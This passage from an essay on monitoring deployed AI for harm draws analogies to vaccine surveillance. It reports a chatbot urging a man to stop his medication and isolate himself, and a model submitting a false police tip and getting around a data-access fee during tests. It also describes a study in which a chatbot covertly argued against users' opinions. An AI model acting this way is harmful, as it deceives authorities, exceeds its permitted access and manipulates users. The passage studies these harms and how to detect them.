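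Heavy chatbot use could also be an early symptom of mania, since people entering a manic episode sleep less, talk more and pursue grand ideas, and a chatbot is available all night. It could be both a symptom and a cause if the chatbot's agreement makes a mild episode worse. This seems to me the most likely explanation for many of these cases, though no study has shown it.

In another case on the list, a chatbot told a man with no reported psychiatric history to stop his prescribed medication, take more ketamine and cut off his friends and family. A transcript like that shows that the chatbot did something dangerous, even if other causes contributed to the harm. It is enough to justify a fix, just as six unusual clots were enough to justify pausing a vaccine, but it cannot show how many people would have stayed well without the chatbot.

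Chatbots may also help some users. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* cites a trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with a therapy chatbot than on a waiting list. If general-purpose chatbots prevent some suicides and contribute to others, the total number of suicides could stay level even while a particular group of users was seriously harmed.

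### The false police tip

Some of the best-documented AI incidents of 2026 happened during developers' own tests. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On one page, from a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene.

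ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after its model sent it. The company told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police department called the delay unacceptable. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that officers did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They found it in the tip site's records, marked as spam.

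The tip did no known damage. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes it alongside other actions from testing or the company's internal use, such as getting around a fee to access data, and says the cases had minimal real-world impact. Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

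The delay is more worrying than the tip itself. In 1999 the CDC had to wait for doctors to report cases of bowel obstruction, but Anthropic had run the test itself and could examine the model's actions as soon as it wished. It had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not prohibited the use of forms. A monitor that checked only for breaches of those rules might have missed the tip, much as weekly vaccine tests miss an illness that isn't on their list.

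Outside reports would not have helped either, because even a detective who read the message would have taken it for a vague tip from a member of the public. Companies that build their own agents on such models may have no one reviewing what the agents do, and the developer may have less freedom to search its customers' records than its own. A similar act by a customer's agent could easily go unnoticed for longer than ten weeks.

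### A change in opinion that nobody would report

Some effects are too small for any one person to notice. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that secretly worked against its users' opinions. They recruited registered voters in three American states, gave them an ordinary version for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other groups kept the ordinary version.

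The final survey had 2,566 respondents. On a yes-or-no measure of support, the covert arguments moved opinion by 1 percentage point in the intended direction. The 95% confidence interval ran from −1.6 to 3.7, so this result alone is compatible with no effect. A more sensitive index of three questions showed a shift of 0.034 standard deviations, with an interval that just touched zero. In a separate comparison, a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved opinion by 21 points.

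The covert version of the chatbot had few chances to work. After five weeks, it had mentioned basic income to only a third of its users. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics for everyone, and the share reached 60%. Seven weekly one-question surveys during the experiment detected nothing.

The index result amounts to the chatbot moving users by a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale, a change no user would have complained about. The experiment could look for it because it had a randomly chosen comparison group. It could also rule out a large effect, which a lack of complaints could not.

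The study's size limited its precision. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true shift of 1 percentage point on the yes-or-no measure, it would have needed about 37,000 people. A company with hundreds of millions of users could reach that number much more easily than a university could. Even a small shift might matter with that many users, because 1 percentage point of 500 million people is 5 million people.

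### Three days or ten weeks

Suppose a new model seriously harms 1 in every 100,000 of its users each week, and the developer gives it to 500 million weekly users at once. If the developer withdraws it after three days, as with GPT-4o, the number harmed is:

500,000,000 × (1 ÷ 100,000) × (3 ÷ 7) ≈ 2,100

If nobody notices for ten weeks, about as long as the false police tip went undetected, it is:

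500,000,000 × (1 ÷ 100,000) × 10 = 50,000

By comparison, the mRNA vaccines had probably caused several hundred cases of myocarditis in young American men when CDC first advised doctors about it.

A weekly risk of 1 in 100,000 adds up to about 1 in 1,900 over a year. If the harm were a first psychotic illness, which already affects very roughly 25 in 100,000 people a year, the model would triple the usual rate. On the first day there would be about 710 extra cases, on top of the 340 expected. Even a system that covered only 3.5% of users, the Vaccine Safety Datalink's share of the American population, would record 37 cases that day instead of the expected 12, which is far beyond any threshold for an alarm.

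A product of this size accumulates enough exposure within hours. The rest of the delay comes from diagnosis and reporting. Without linked records, detection depends on someone suspecting the chatbot and reporting that suspicion.

| Time until withdrawal | People harmed | Reports if 1 in 100 is reported | Reports if 1 in 1,000 is reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three days | 2,100 | 21 | 2 |
| Ten weeks | 50,000 | 500 | 50 |

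The reports would be scattered across dozens of countries and languages, among police forces, newspapers, clinics and the company's own help desk. Fifty could be made without anyone connecting them. The Human Line Project took six months to gather its 185 usable accounts. A three-day response is realistic for a fault that shows in the text of conversations, but ten weeks would be quick for an illness that shows only in hospital.

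Speed would help less if the harm affected only a small vulnerable group, each of them once and soon after first use. It would then hurt 5,000 people in total, most of them within about a week, so a developer that caught it in two weeks would prevent few more injuries than one that took ten.

### Harms that come too late to catch

Monitoring protects people by using the first cases of harm to prevent later ones. If a model helps someone release a dangerous pathogen or shut down a power grid, the first case may already be a catastrophe that withdrawing the model the next day would not undo.

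A record without such catastrophes is weak evidence that they are unlikely. By the rule of three, 100 weeks without one are compatible with a risk of up to 3% a week, which would mean about an 80% chance of at least one in the following year. The true risk may be far lower, but two years without a catastrophe are not enough to establish that. Evidence has to come from tests before release, security around the model, and near misses that developers look for.

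Very slow harms are a different problem. If heavy chatbot use in childhood impaired people's judgement or friendships ten years later, doctors and teachers would see the results only after a generation had grown up with it. By then, researchers might have few unexposed people of the same age to compare them with, and the models responsible would have been out of use for years.
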